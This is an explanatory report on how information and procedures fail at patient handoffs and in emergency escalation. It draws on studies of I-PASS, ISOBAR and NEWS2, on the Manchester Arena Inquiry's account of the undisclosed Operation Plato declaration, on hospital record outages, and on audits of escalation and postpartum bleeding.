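Even a precise estimate close to zero would not rule out rare, serious harm. In the Québec data, 837 patients died after visits with a handoff. If lost information had caused 20 of those deaths, it would have raised the death rate by about 2.5 percent, far too little for a study of this size to detect. If incoming doctors had also saved 20 patients by spotting mistakes, the death rate would not have changed. The 20 deaths would still have been preventable, and a hospital could try to prevent them while keeping the fresh look that saved the other patients.

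Studies of deaths and long stays also leave out most near misses. They would count the German adrenaline accident, for example, only if it led to an outcome they measure.

In the Dutch study of calls ahead to the hospital, missing information was not linked to patient outcomes. *The quality of pre-announcement communication and the accuracy of estimated arrival time* followed 193 patients whom crews had announced as critically ill. The crews left out at least one vital sign for about 86 percent of them. The researchers suggest that outcomes didn't suffer because emergency staff assume the worst when information is missing and call in the larger team, and because they can take a new blood pressure as soon as the patient arrives. This protects the patient but can harm others. Forty percent of the announced patients turned out not to be critical, and the researchers cite studies in which other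 patients waited longer because staff had gone to a trauma call. A study that follows only the patient in the handoff can't detect this harm. The sample was also small, and only 28 patients had a complete set of vital signs to compare the rest with.

### The claim that miscommunication causes most serious errors

Articles about handoffs often cite a far more alarming estimate, that poor communication between staff during a patient's transfer plays a part in 80 percent of serious medical errors. Infection Control Today's *Moving Toward a Gold Standard in Patient Handoff Protocols* (2016) takes this estimate from a 2012 report by the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals.

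The figure changes as writers repeat it. *Lack of association* also attributes an estimate of 80 percent to the Commission, but for all communication failures between caregivers, most of which might have nothing to do with a transfer. Harvard Medical School says in an article on I-PASS that miscommunication contributes to about two thirds of serious adverse events. AHRQ cites the Commission for a lower figure, that communication failures were at least partly responsible for 30 percent of US malpractice claims. These numbers need not agree, because errors, adverse events and malpractice claims are different things, but none of them is an estimate of how many patients would have been unharmed if the handoff had gone well.

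The two-thirds figure comes from "sentinel events", the Commission's name for the most serious incidents in hospitals. Investigators already know the incident ended badly, and they can usually find a conversation that might have gone better. They can also list several causes for one event. AHRQ's review quotes earlier researchers who found that handoff failures typically contribute to a cascade of failures and are seldom the only cause.

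The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem with these figures. In the Dutch study, vital signs were missing from nearly all the calls about patients who survived. An investigator who looked only at the patients who died would probably have found the same gaps in most cases and might have blamed the phone call. To show that poor communication causes harm, researchers need to know how often it happens when the patient does well. Counts of serious incidents are still useful for finding out how a particular failure happened and for noticing failures too rare to show up in an average.

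### Does I-PASS reduce errors?

The strongest evidence for structured handoffs concerns I-PASS. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) reports that harmful medical errors fell by 30 percent after nine pediatric residency programs adopted it. Medical errors of all kinds fell by 23 percent, a figure that Zou and colleagues cite in arguing for standard handoffs.

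Starmer and colleagues then took the program to 32 hospitals, including 12 community hospitals, and to doctors who treat adults. Each month they asked residents how many patients had been harmed because of a problematic handoff during their latest period on the ward. Reports of major harm fell from 1.7 to 0.9 per resident per year, and reports of minor harm from 17.5 to 9.3, a drop of 47 percent overall. The share of spoken handoffs with all five I-PASS elements rose from 20 to 66 percent. The share of handoffs with good contingency plans, meaning instructions for what to do if a given problem arises, rose from 29 to 78 percent.

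The 47 percent probably overstates the benefit. The study had no comparison hospitals, so the figure also includes any other improvements over the same months, such as those from residents' growing experience. The researchers chose 32 of 80 applicant hospitals, partly for their institutional support and the strength of their teams. The residents who reported the harm also knew that their hospital had just adopted a method meant to prevent it, so some may have stopped blaming handoffs for problems they would have blamed on them before. But training could also have made residents better at noticing bad handoffs, which would have hidden some of the benefit.

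Several of the researchers own shares in a company that helps hospitals adopt I-PASS. Starmer and colleagues disclose this. They say that they designed the study before the company existed and that statisticians with no ties to the company analyzed the data.

Better measures are possible. *Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions* (McCarthy, Motala and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of AHRQ's review, reports that in the Boston pilot that led to I-PASS, the doctors who judged each suspected error did not know whether it came from before or after the change. Random assignment is harder because staff who have learned the new method move between teams, shifts and sites and soon use it in the comparison group too, as *A Surgical Handover System for Patient Physiology and Safety* explains.

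McCarthy and colleagues found only four randomized trials among 13 studies of structured handoffs. In one of them, 61 doctors in seven German intensive care wards used a tablet with a checklist called ISBAR3, an extended version of SBAR that includes read-back. In the comparison periods, they used the same tablet with an irrelevant checklist, which covered things like vaccination and insurance. Across 1,038 admissions, ISBAR3 made no significant difference to deaths, length of stay or returns to intensive care. The trial was a pilot, and deaths are an insensitive measure of handoff quality. Still, it is a warning that a checklist may not help much without thorough training. The doctors had received only brief instructions, whereas I-PASS came with a two-hour workshop, role-play, and senior doctors who observed handoffs and gave feedback.

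The full I-PASS program probably prevents some errors, though nobody knows how many. There is much less reason to think a hospital can get the same result by giving its staff only a mnemonic.

### Order, attention or read-back?

COPTER-PED, a study at a children's emergency department in Jena, Germany, gives some idea of what a mnemonic does without formal training. Bietke, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *ISOBAR Implementation for Patient Handover Between Rescue Services and Pediatric Emergency Department*, observed 107 handoffs from ambulance crews over four phases. At first the crews spoke as they liked. The researchers then put up a poster of the ISOBAR mnemonic and reminded people to use it. In the third phase they removed the poster and stopped the reminders, and in the fourth they brought both back with larger signs.

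Crews passed on 22 percent more key facts per handoff in the last phase than in the first, up from 6.7 to 8.15, and their speaking time did not change significantly. When questioned afterwards, doctors remembered 16 percent more than in the first phase and nurses about 10 percent more. COPTER, an earlier study by the same group in the adult department, found a 20 percent improvement in staff recall.

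Crews followed the ISOBAR format only about half the time, and those who did passed on information no more efficiently than those who didn't. Adherence was highest, at 58 percent, in the phase without posters or reminders, when the efficiency score fell most of the way back to its starting level. The study included so few handoffs that it could easily have missed a modest benefit from following the format. The efficiency score, its main measure, was not significantly higher at the end than at the beginning, although the count of key facts was.

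Bietke and colleagues conclude that good communication matters more than strict compliance. The results suggest that the order of the letters is not very important. A poster may work mainly by reminding the crew that certain facts matter, so a crew could mention the allergies before the blood pressure without losing the benefit. Being watched can't alone explain the improvement, because observers were there in every phase, including the first.

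Attention could also explain much of the I-PASS results. The program gave residents feedback from senior doctors and made handoffs a priority for the whole department, and the Boston pilot had moved handoffs to a quiet, private room. Any of these changes might help even residents who never learned the mnemonic. But the effect of reminders may fade, as it seems to have done in Jena when the posters came down.

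Read-back has a good rationale but very little direct evidence. In the 32 hospitals, the share of handoffs in which the receiver gave a good summary rose from 31 to 83 percent while reported harm fell. But contingency plans, patient summaries and written notes improved at the same time, so read-back's share of the benefit is unknown. The German intensive care trial also included read-back without testing it separately, and found no effect on outcomes.

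Read-back is also limited because a receiver can only repeat what the sender has said. In the filmed US trauma handoffs, crews had said only about a fifth of the lost facts aloud. Perfect read-back might have saved those, but it would have helped with the rest only if hearing the summary reminded the crew of something they had left out. A list of required contents is aimed at the larger problem of facts that crews never mention.

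The two methods therefore probably work best together, but that is a guess. Testing it would mean keeping the format and training the same while asking receivers to repeat the plan back only in some weeks. Some would no doubt keep doing it in the other weeks, which would make any benefit harder to detect.

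## What happens when people at a handoff do not know the procedure?

Checklists and read-back mainly keep facts from being lost, but a receiver can have all the facts and still fail, like the intensive care staff who did not know how to work an unfamiliar syringe pump.

Procedural knowledge can be missing in four ways. Suppose the woman with the chest infection gets worse at 21:00. Her night nurse has heard everything about her and can see that she needs the intensive care team.

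| What the nurse does not know | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| That a procedure exists | The nurse rings the team's daytime number instead of the switchboard, and nobody answers. |
| That someone has activated it | Intensive care filled up at 19:00, so the hospital started its overflow plan. The nurse has read the plan but thinks this is a normal night, and asks for a bed that isn't there. |
| Their own part in it | The nurse thinks the ward doctor makes the call. The doctor thinks the nurse has already made it. |
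| Who may decide | The team has a bed, but the ward waits for a senior doctor to approve a move that the doctor on duty could have ordered. |

These gaps need different remedies. Training can teach people that a plan exists and what their role in it is, but someone has to tell them during the incident that the plan is in effect. When several organizations respond together, as when a driverless car blocks a fire crew, they also have to agree beforehand on who makes the decisions.

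### The Manchester Arena response

On May 22, 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people in the City Room, the foyer of the Manchester Arena, as a concert ended. The second volume of the report from Sir John Saunders's public inquiry, the Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), reconstructs the emergency response almost minute by minute.

Inspector Dale Sexton, the duty officer of Greater Manchester Police, became both the strategic and the tactical commander of the police response at 22:34. At 22:40 he took on two firearms command roles as well. At 22:47 he declared Operation Plato, the national plan for responding to an attack by a marauding armed terrorist, but he did not tell the fire or ambulance services.

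| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 22:31 | The police receive the first emergency call. |
| 22:40 | The fire service's duty liaison officer hears of the attack and sends crews to Philips Park fire station. |
| 22:43 | Armed police make a first check of the City Room. |
| 22:47 | Sexton declares Operation Plato. |
| 22:53 | The first paramedic enters the City Room. |
| 23:39 | The last living casualty leaves the City Room. |
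| 00:15 | The police tell a fire officer at their headquarters about Plato. |
| 00:18 | The police tell the ambulance service's tactical commander. |
| 00:36 | The first fire engine arrives. |
| 00:54 | The ambulance commander at the scene learns of Plato. |

So the fire service learned of Plato after 88 minutes and the ambulance service after 91. Even then, not everyone in the fire service knew. At 00:15, the police told one fire officer about Plato. In the same minute, another fire officer asked the fire control room whether anyone had declared it, and the control room said no.

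The ambulance service's tactical commander arrived at police headquarters at 23:12. Three minutes later, the police told her that a suicide bomber had carried out the attack, that 20 people were dead including the bomber, and that it was not a shooting. This described the task state well, but she heard about Plato only an hour later, from a different police commander who had taken over at midnight. Perhaps this is another case of someone new noticing an omission.

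### What each service assumed

The fire service believed a gunman might be at large. According to Police Professional's *Fire service was left in “information vacuum” by GMP*, someone had mistaken shrapnel wounds for bullet wounds and told its control room about an "active shooter". The fire service could not reach the duty officer or other senior police officers to check. It followed its guidance for such attacks and assembled its crews at a distance.

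The Independent quotes Saunders's finding that fire engines from Manchester Central station drove away from the incident, past ambulances heading the other way. The liaison officer, who was in effect running the fire service's response, got lost on his 20-mile drive to Philips Park. The service's average time to reach an incident is six minutes, according to ITV News' *Arena inquiry* (2021), but firefighters did not enter the railway station next to the arena until 00:49, more than two hours after their control room heard of the explosion.

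The fire service was already behaving as if there were a gunman, so the missing Plato message may not explain this delay. Hearing that the police had declared Plato, their plan for armed attackers, might only have confirmed its fears. The fire service needed to talk to somebody who knew what the City Room was like. The Inquiry later recommended a hotline to the duty officer for such incidents.

Ambulance crews reached the scene, but only three paramedics went into the City Room. The others treated people on the station concourse. Police officers, arena staff and members of the public carried the injured there on advertising boards, crowd barriers and tables. People in the City Room heard the sirens outside and expected many more paramedics to come in.

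A person who does not know another team's part in a procedure cannot tell when it isn't being done. Most responders from the other services didn't notice that the firefighters were missing. Saunders suggests that they did not appreciate what firefighters could do, although the fire service had suitable stretchers and was trained to help move the injured.

The Independent reports that Greater Manchester Police had written a contingency plan for the arena, but British Transport Police, who were responsible for policing the station, did not know about it. Unarmed officers in Greater Manchester had no training in what Operation Plato was, according to Police Professional's *Chief constable apologises ‘unreservedly’ for ‘inadequate’ response to Manchester Arena bombing*. Greater Manchester Police also had three Plato plans, and Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response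 ‘overburdened by number of tasks’* quotes Saunders as saying that officers in vital roles disagreed about which one to follow.

It was also unclear who was in charge. The police commander in the City Room thought it was safe enough for rescuers without special protection. Firearms officers there agreed, and so did the only paramedic present during the first 44 minutes. Nobody asked the police for their view, and the commanders who could have sent more rescuers in had less information than the people already inside. The two police forces did not agree which of them was leading until 01:16.

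### JESIP and METHANE

Britain already had shared procedures for this kind of emergency, the Joint Emergency Services Interoperability Principles (JESIP). Under JESIP, commanders from the police, fire and ambulance services should meet in one place, keep each other informed and assess the risk together. The Conversation's *What psychology tells us about the failure of the emergency services* adds that the services share a model for making joint decisions.

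In Manchester, the commanders did not meet. Between 22:40 and 22:43, the fire service chose Philips Park as the gathering point, British Transport Police chose a car park, and the ambulance service chose the fire station that the fire engines were leaving. At 22:50, a paramedic at the scene told ambulance control to send everyone to Hunts Bank, next to the arena, while a senior colleague told it to keep using the fire station. Ambulance control chose Hunts Bank at 23:00.

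METHANE is a format for reporting from the scene. Its letters stand for major incident, exact location, type of incident, hazards, access routes, number of casualties, and emergency services present or needed. The last item should have shown that the fire service was absent. The Inquiry's chronology lists METHANE messages at 22:54, 22:58 and 23:23, but each went to the sender's own control room. Police operators tried out a shared radio channel for the control rooms at 23:58, 19 minutes after the last living casualty left the City Room.

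A format can ensure that a message is complete, but somebody still has to decide who receives it. British Transport Police declared a major incident, the first item in the format, at 22:39. They told the ambulance service but not Greater Manchester Police, who made their own declaration at 00:57.

### Was it right to keep the plan secret?

Sexton told the Inquiry that he had stayed silent on purpose. BBC News' *Manchester Arena Inquiry* reports that he thought the rules would make the area a "hot zone", so rescuers would have to leave the injured untreated while armed police dealt with any gunman. With armed officers searching and paramedics already at work, he took what he called a calculated risk. The Inquiry did not accept this explanation and attributed the omission to the number of tasks he was handling.

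Whatever his reasons were, he was right that following the plan rigidly could have left the room without help. But the plan also allows for warm and cold zones, where the danger is lower. A counter-terrorism witness in BBC News' *Manchester response 'not as expected', counter-terror boss says* described the services agreeing on these zones together, along with a plan to treat and evacuate casualties. The witness struggled to imagine a case where the police should declare Plato and not tell the other services. If the plan no longer fitted the facts, the police could have changed the zones or called Plato off. Because they did not tell the fire service about Plato, it had to guess how dangerous the scene was and had no way to correct that guess.

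Saunders concluded that John Atkinson would probably have survived with a better emergency response, and that there was a remote possibility of saving Saffie-Rose Roussos. Atkinson left the City Room 46 minutes after the first emergency call, and his ambulance did not set off until midnight. Too much went wrong in that time to attribute his death to one missing message.

### When the record system goes down

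When a hospital's electronic record system fails, staff must take over its work at once, and there is no sender to question. Suppose it fails at 17:50, just before the woman with the chest infection has her blood test. Her nurse knows which result would mean moving her to another unit, but normally reads results in the system that has failed. If the nurse expects the laboratory to phone and the laboratory expects the ward to collect a printout, nobody will act on a result that crosses the abort threshold.

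Results like hers are often affected during downtime, as hospitals call these periods. Larsen, Fong and colleagues searched 80,381 reports of safety events and found 76 that explicitly described an event during downtime. Becker's Hospital Review's *5 study insights into patient safety events when EHRs go down* reports that 48.7 percent of the 76 involved laboratory orders and results, and 14.5 percent involved ordering or giving drugs. Identifying patients was a frequent problem.

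In 46 percent of the reports, the hospital had no downtime procedure or staff had not followed it. Staff had followed one successfully in only 27.6 percent, or 21 reports, and the remaining quarter presumably did not include this information. These shares don't show how often procedures fail in general, because an outage that staff handle well produces no report. The 46 percent also combines two problems with different remedies, since some hospitals need to write a procedure and others need to find out why staff don't follow the one they have. Following a procedure did not always prevent a safety event, as the 21 reports show.

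*Nursing Downtime Preparedness*, a toolkit from the American Nursing Informatics Association, acknowledges that many nurses are unfamiliar with their hospital's downtime policies and that some policies are inadequate for a long outage.

Outages can last for weeks. The US hospital chain Ascension detected a ransomware attack on May 8, 2024, and did not finish restoring its electronic records until mid-June. A procedure for a four-hour failure might tell nurses to write on paper and type everything in afterwards. In a two-week outage, the hospital also has to decide who keeps the paper chart when a patient changes wards, how a new doctor finds last week's results, and who may cancel operations. Returning to electronic records is another handoff, in which staff can easily miss a drug recorded only on paper.

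### Why written procedures stay unknown

Emergency procedures are hard to learn on the job because people seldom use them. A nurse who works three 12-hour shifts a week covers 3 of the week's 14 shifts. If the record system fails for one random shift a year, this nurse has about a one in five chance of being there. After three such failures, 49 percent of the nurses who had stayed throughout would never have worked through one:

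(11/14) × (11/14) × (11/14) = 0.49

Turnover makes this worse, because the people who remember the last outage leave and their replacements have only the document. Agency staff, who may be working in the building for the first time, might not know where to find it. Some will follow a procedure they know from another hospital, which can be harder for colleagues to spot than not knowing any procedure.

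In Manchester, the first people to arrive often had little or no knowledge of the plans, which the Inquiry found was true of many non-specialists. It recommended that ordinary ambulance staff, not just specialist teams, take part in exercises with other services, and it made a similar recommendation for the fire control room. When each service trains separately, people can learn their own part well and still have false expectations of the other services.

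Services can also teach too many versions of a handoff procedure. All 190 Scottish clinicians in the *Critcomms* survey used more than one handoff mnemonic, and the most popular, ATMIST, was the first choice of only 36 percent. On average, respondents rated the lack of a clear professional lead as "sometimes" a barrier. Jamshidi, Khani Jazani and colleagues (2023), in *Facilitators and barriers to collaboration between pre-hospital emergency and emergency department*, describe the opposite problem at a hospital in Fasa, Iran. A nurse there said the hospital had no specific protocol for receiving patients from ambulances, and crews lost time because nobody was in charge of admitting them.

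Supervisors might have caught some of the omissions in Manchester, but almost all the senior commanders told the Inquiry that it was not their job to check what their subordinates had done. Saunders disagreed. He thought commanders could have quickly corrected serious omissions by checking as they took up their posts.

### Do exercises and action cards help?

Exercises can reveal these gaps but don't close them by themselves. In 2016, the Manchester services rehearsed a suicide bombing at a shopping center in an exercise called Winchester Accord. Firefighters arrived an hour and a half late, according to The Independent's *Manchester Arena inquiry*. Counter Terror Business' *Manchester terrorism training exercise 'quite a disaster'* reports a fire officer's evidence that the fire and ambulance services had both been expecting a call from the police duty officer or a firearms commander. The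 same failure occurred a year later in the response to the Manchester Arena bombing. Greater Manchester Police have since admitted that they did not act on lessons from earlier exercises that could have eased the burden on the duty officer.

The force was also slow to learn from the real attack. More than nine months later, its leaders still had not realized that Sexton never passed on the Plato declaration. Their chief constable told an earlier review that Sexton had passed it on.

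An action card lists the steps for one role, so it suits a task that somebody performs once in a career. The Inquiry recommended that police officers always have their role cards within reach. A card helps most with the third gap, not knowing one's own part, and could also list who may decide. It does not help people who have not heard that the plan is running. One card may not have been enough for Sexton, who held several command roles and would have needed a card for each. Someone else would still have had to check that he had made the calls.

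Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service's *GMFRS improvements since 2017* describes one encouraging later incident. When the police declared Operation Plato, the fire control room followed its revised action cards and sent crews to the scene and to an agreed meeting point. This is the fire service's own account of a single incident, and the revised cards were only one of many changes since the bombing.

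Evidence for joint training is thin in hospitals too. Several of the 17 people whom Jamshidi and colleagues interviewed said that ambulance and emergency department staff worked together better after attending the same classes. But staff who choose to attend may already be more cooperative, and the study did not measure whether patients got care faster. One participant also said that friends hand patients over quickly because they skip trivial matters. This can lose important information if they misjudge what is trivial.

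The evidence on downtime is mostly recommendations. PSNet's *Emergency preparedness* (2022) summarizes a medication safety alert that calls for training, planning, simulation and support from leaders. *Contingency Planning* (2025), a self-assessment guide for hospitals, asks clinicians and other staff to review their readiness together and keep reviewing it. Both suggestions are sensible, but neither is backed by a measured effect on errors.

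Services could test drills without waiting for another disaster. They could measure the time from a declaration until every control room and every commander at the scene can state which plan is running and what their own part is. On May 22, 2017, the ambulance commander at the scene took 127 minutes to learn that Plato was running. Greater Manchester has since held an exercise three times to test how notifications and METHANE messages spread between organizations, which is close to this test. Hospitals could run a similar test for downtime by switching one ward to paper without notice and asking whoever is on shift, including agency nurses, how the next blood result will reach them.

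## Why does escalation fail even when a threshold is written down?

Many of the people who responded to the Manchester bombing did not know their plan. Nurses on British hospital wards, by contrast, regularly see their escalation threshold because it is part of a chart they fill in several times a day. Even so, staff fail to escalate between 10 and 50 percent of the cases they should, according to earlier estimates cited in *Successfully initiating an escalation of care in acute ward settings* (Ede, Kent and colleagues, 2024).

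A threshold works only if someone takes the measurements, notices that the patient has crossed it and calls for help, and someone else listens and treats the patient. Staff also deliberately ignore many alerts because most are false alarms. Some patients become seriously ill without reaching the threshold.

### How NEWS2 works

NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score, combines seven routine observations into one number. The Royal College of Physicians published it in 2017, and NHS England requires acute hospitals to use it. Each observation gets up to 3 points, depending on how far it is from normal, and the nurse adds them up. The table shows the score for the woman with the chest infection, using invented readings from her first afternoon on the ward.

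| Observation | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | Her reading | Her points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation (Scale 2) | 88–92, or higher without extra oxygen | 86–87, or 93–94 on oxygen | 84–85, or 95–96 on oxygen | 83 or lower, or 97 and above on oxygen | 90 | 0 |
| Extra oxygen | No | | Yes | | Yes | 2 |
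| Systolic blood pressure | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or lower, 220 or higher | 108 | 1 |
| Pulse | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or lower, 131 or higher | 88 | 0 |
| Consciousness | Alert | | | Newly confused, or not fully awake | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or higher | 35.0 or lower | 37.8 | 0 |

Her total is 5, which is the usual threshold for an urgent call.

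| Total | Repeat the observations | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | At least every 12 hours | Routine care |
| 1–4 | At least every 4 to 6 hours | A registered nurse decides whether to check more often or escalate |
| 3 for any single observation | At least hourly | The nurse tells the medical team, which reviews the patient |
| 5–6 | At least hourly | The nurse calls the medical team immediately for an urgent assessment |
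| 7 or more | Continuously | The nurse immediately calls a more senior doctor, and a team with critical care skills makes an emergency assessment |

The national table has no time limit for the doctor and no fallback if nobody answers, so each hospital has to add these.

The total can also be wrong if a handoff omits which of NEWS2's two oxygen saturation scales applies. This patient belongs on Scale 2 because too much oxygen makes her retain carbon dioxide. A nurse who didn't know this would use Scale 1, which gives 3 points for a saturation of 90, and would get a total of 8 instead of 5. If the nurse then turned up the oxygen until the saturation reached 96, the Scale 1 total would drop to 5 and the patient would seem to be improving. Her correct total, on Scale 2, would rise from 5 to 7 because that scale adds points for too much oxygen.

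NEWS2 gives 2 points for any amount of extra oxygen, so her total would not change if she went from needing a little to needing a lot. Staff do take such increases into account. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* (Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues, 2024) studied 765 admissions to respiratory care in Nottingham. Among patients on the highest amounts of oxygen, 16 percent of observations led to an urgent medical review if the amount of oxygen given had just gone up, compared with 4.7 percent if it had not.

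### From measurement to treatment

Escalation starts with measurement. *A retrospective records review comparing the care of patients* (Ede, Pickworth and colleagues, 2025) covered 390 patients at two English NHS organizations who had scored 7 or more on a ward. Of these, 340 survived without going to intensive care, and 50 went to intensive care and later died. Staff had repeated the observations within an hour for only 53 percent of the survivors. Gonem and colleagues cite an estimate that one set of observations takes five minutes, so hourly checks on seven patients take 35 minutes of nursing time every hour.

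Staff then have to recognize what the measurements mean. *Nurses' Communication of Their Critical Thinking, Clinical Reasoning and Clinical Judgement* (Jones, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at a hospital in Perth, Australia. One of the researchers was collecting data there when she heard a heart monitor alarming with nobody responding, so she asked the nurse coordinating the shift about it. The coordinator replied that the medical team knew, then remarked under her breath that the reading met the emergency criteria and went to get a nurse to check the patient.

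Some patients worry staff but score below the escalation threshold. In Nottingham, 101 of the 687 urgent reviews outside office hours (about 15 percent) concerned patients who scored below 5. This figure counts only patients whom somebody noticed despite the low score, so it doesn't measure the share of deteriorating patients that the threshold misses, though people sometimes describe it that way. Nobody knows how many others there were. In a 2024 study, Ede and colleagues observed 151 escalations on English wards and found that something other than the score, such as bleeding or chest pain, had prompted 51 percent of them.

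Even when a patient has crossed the threshold, staff often don't escalate. In the records review by Ede and colleagues, staff followed the local escalation policy for 43 percent of the survivors and 72 percent of the patients who died. The review cites an Australian emergency department where staff did not escalate 47.6 percent of the patients they should have, and a study of several hospitals where staff escalated only 42 percent. It can also be hard to work out whom to call. One nurse manager in the 2024 study had 38 patients under nine different consultants on a single shift.

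Escalation may fail because the person who answers doesn't take the call seriously. A nurse in Perth said a doctor had talked down to her and she felt unable to call back. Another politely asked a doctor about a patient's low blood pressure and got no help until she became blunt. A third gave up on the shift coordinator and phoned the doctor herself. Jones and colleagues also interviewed doctors, one of whom described constant calls about readings he had already said he was comfortable with.

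Finally, a doctor has to reassess the patient and give any treatment needed. Within four hours of the high score, doctors had reassessed 90 percent of the patients who later died but only 48 percent of the survivors. A review does not always lead to new treatment, and sometimes it shouldn't. In Nottingham, 57.6 percent of urgent reviews changed the patient's treatment. In the rest, the doctor found the patient stable, saw that a plan was already in place or had nothing further to offer.

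### Why most alerts are false

Staff discount alerts partly because deterioration is rare. Suppose nurses take 1,000 sets of observations, and 20 of them (2 percent) come from deteriorating patients. The score has a sensitivity of 85 percent, so it flags 17 of those 20. Its specificity is 90 percent, so it also wrongly flags 98 of the other 980.

- True alerts: 20 × 0.85 = 17
- False alerts: 980 × 0.10 = 98
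- Share of alerts that are true: 17 ÷ (17 + 98) = 0.148, or about one in seven

A score that sounds accurate can still be wrong in six out of seven alerts. A nurse who has learned this from experience will check the patient before phoning a doctor, and may stop phoning for some kinds of alert.

A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more patients. If sensitivity fell to 70 percent and specificity rose to 95 percent, there would be 14 true alerts and 49 false ones, so 22 percent of alerts would be true, but the score would miss six deteriorating patients instead of three. The best threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. The same arithmetic applies to alerts from machine-learning models.

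NEWS2 can produce more than 35 alerts per 100 patient-days in a typical acute hospital, according to research that Gonem and colleagues cite. A full ward of 28 beds would get about ten a day. Respiratory wards get many more because their patients often have abnormal breathing and need oxygen. In the Nottingham study, 8,971 sets of observations taken outside office hours over six months scored 5 or more, or about 49 a day. A 20-minute review of each would have taken about 16 hours of doctors' time a day.

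Only 586 of these high scores, or 6.5 percent, led to an urgent review. Not all of the rest were failures, because a patient who stays at 5 overnight can produce a high score every hour even after a doctor has made a plan. Nottingham also employs experienced nurses who see every score in the hospital and decide which patients the doctors should visit.

This filter seems to pick out many of the right patients. More than half of the reviews changed the treatment. The share was lowest, at 38 percent, when the score was exactly 5, and it was higher even for patients who scored below 5. Gonem and colleagues suggest that nurses call about low scores when they are really worried, but may call about a 5 because the protocol tells them to.

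Of the 437 admissions without urgent review out of hours, 7.3 percent, or about 32, ended in death. The study can't show how many of these patients the filter missed, because further treatment may not have helped some of them, while others may have needed a call that nobody made.

### Three reasons for a missing record

The Perth study, published in November 2026, shows why it is a mistake to treat every missing record of an escalation as the same failure, as audits often do. The researcher searched ward observation charts for patients whose readings called for closer monitoring or a review but whose charts showed no escalation. She then asked the nurses why.

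| What had happened | Nurses | What might help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The nurse did not know that escalation was due | 6 | Training, or a chart that makes the trigger harder to miss |
| The nurse had decided not to escalate | 13 | It depends on whether the decision was sound |
| The nurse had escalated but had not recorded it | 15 | Quicker ways to record a call |

The charts alone showed 34 apparent failures to escalate, but in 15 of these cases the nurse had made the call. More training on thresholds would have been relevant to only six of the nurses, and it might even have annoyed the 13 who knew the rule and had decided not to follow it.

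These numbers come from one hospital and rest on what the nurses told a researcher who also worked there, so they are not rates for nurses in general. Some of the 15 may have preferred to say they forgot to write something down. The chart was also simpler than NEWS2, with a trigger for each vital sign instead of a total score.

Nearly all the gaps were at the lower trigger levels. When a patient met the criteria for a more urgent review or the emergency team, nurses almost always followed the protocol. One nurse had deliberately not called the emergency team, and two had waited briefly to see whether the patient recovered before requesting a review.

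### Firmer rules or more judgment?

Jones and colleagues argue that many of these nurses were pausing to think rather than failing to escalate. One nurse questioned the point of calling about a systolic blood pressure of 109 when the patient seemed well and a reading just over 110 would not have triggered anything, but she eventually followed the protocol. The nurse who did not call the emergency team was looking after a 20-year-old autistic man whose pressure had been in the 90s since he was admitted. When it fell to 75, he had no symptoms and she knew that an emergency response would distress him, so she called a doctor from his own team and they made a plan together.

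Her decision sounds sensible, but the study did not check whether patients came to harm after nurses chose not to escalate. Interviewers also asked nurses to explain their reasoning, including how they knew their decisions were well-founded, and most people can give reasons afterwards even for a bad decision.

The English records give some support to clinical judgment. All 390 patients had scored 7 or more, but staff were more likely to escalate those who later died, so staff seem to have recognized differences that the scores did not fully capture. The patients who died also had a higher median score (9 compared with 8), which explains part of the difference in escalation.

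Ede and colleagues compared survivors who avoided intensive care with patients who died after being admitted to it. This leaves out patients who died on the ward because nobody called intensive care, and they matter most for judging the policy. The study can show that staff are good at telling apart the two groups it compared, but not how often staff make a fatal mistake.

Firm rules protect junior staff. A nurse in Perth who dreaded phoning doctors would apologize and explain that the chart required the call. If the rule had left the decision to her, she might not have called. Firm rules also work better when the trigger is extreme, because there are fewer false alarms and less room for argument.

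One way to combine the two is to let nurses adjust the score. Jones and colleagues cite research on an "individual early warning score" that allows this, and report that it did not compromise patient safety. They also suggest adding a space to the chart for nurses to record their reasoning. In their example, a nurse whose patient has just returned from a walk decides to recheck the patient's blood pressure in ten minutes and then reconsider.

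That rule seems good for the lower triggers, as long as the nurse must record both the reason and the time of the next check. Auditors could then tell a decision from an oversight. For the highest triggers, the call should probably stay compulsory. The main drawback is the extra writing, since nearly half of the 34 nurses had already failed to record a call they had made.

### When nobody knows the total

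Even a nurse who always follows the rules can't apply a threshold without the number it refers to. Blood loss after a birth adds up over several hours, and a team that takes over partway through can measure only what the woman loses after that.

Suppose a protocol requires staff to call a senior obstetrician once a woman has lost 1,000 ml of blood. A midwife at home estimates a loss of 400 ml, the ambulance crew 300 ml and the hospital team 350 ml. She has lost 1,050 ml in total, but no team has seen more than 400 ml. If each team tells the next only that she has been bleeding, nobody will call the obstetrician.

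*Lessons learned from nationwide perinatal audit of severe postpartum haemorrhage* (Broeders, Koenen and colleagues, 2026) describes local teams in the Netherlands reviewing the care of 116 women who had lost at least 2,500 ml of blood within a day of giving birth or had needed a hysterectomy. One woman bled slowly while several professionals handed her care from one to the next, and not all of them knew how much blood she had lost by what time. This was a single quoted case, so the audit does not show how common the problem is.

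The reviewers found 234 things that could have gone better, and thought 114 had possibly or probably contributed to the bleeding. Nearly half of the 234 concerned guidelines and standards, 22 percent the organization of care, and 17 percent communication and documentation. Some protocols lacked clear escalation thresholds. In one region, staff were unsure whether to refer a woman to the hospital when she had lost less than 2,000 ml of blood.

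Other cases failed at the first step, noticing the bleeding, or the last, getting the woman treated. A recovery room nurse did not check under a woman's covers for bleeding, and a colleague who came to collect her found her lying in a pool of blood. Another woman waited an hour for an operating room. One hospital was full and refused to take a woman who had lost more than two liters of blood.

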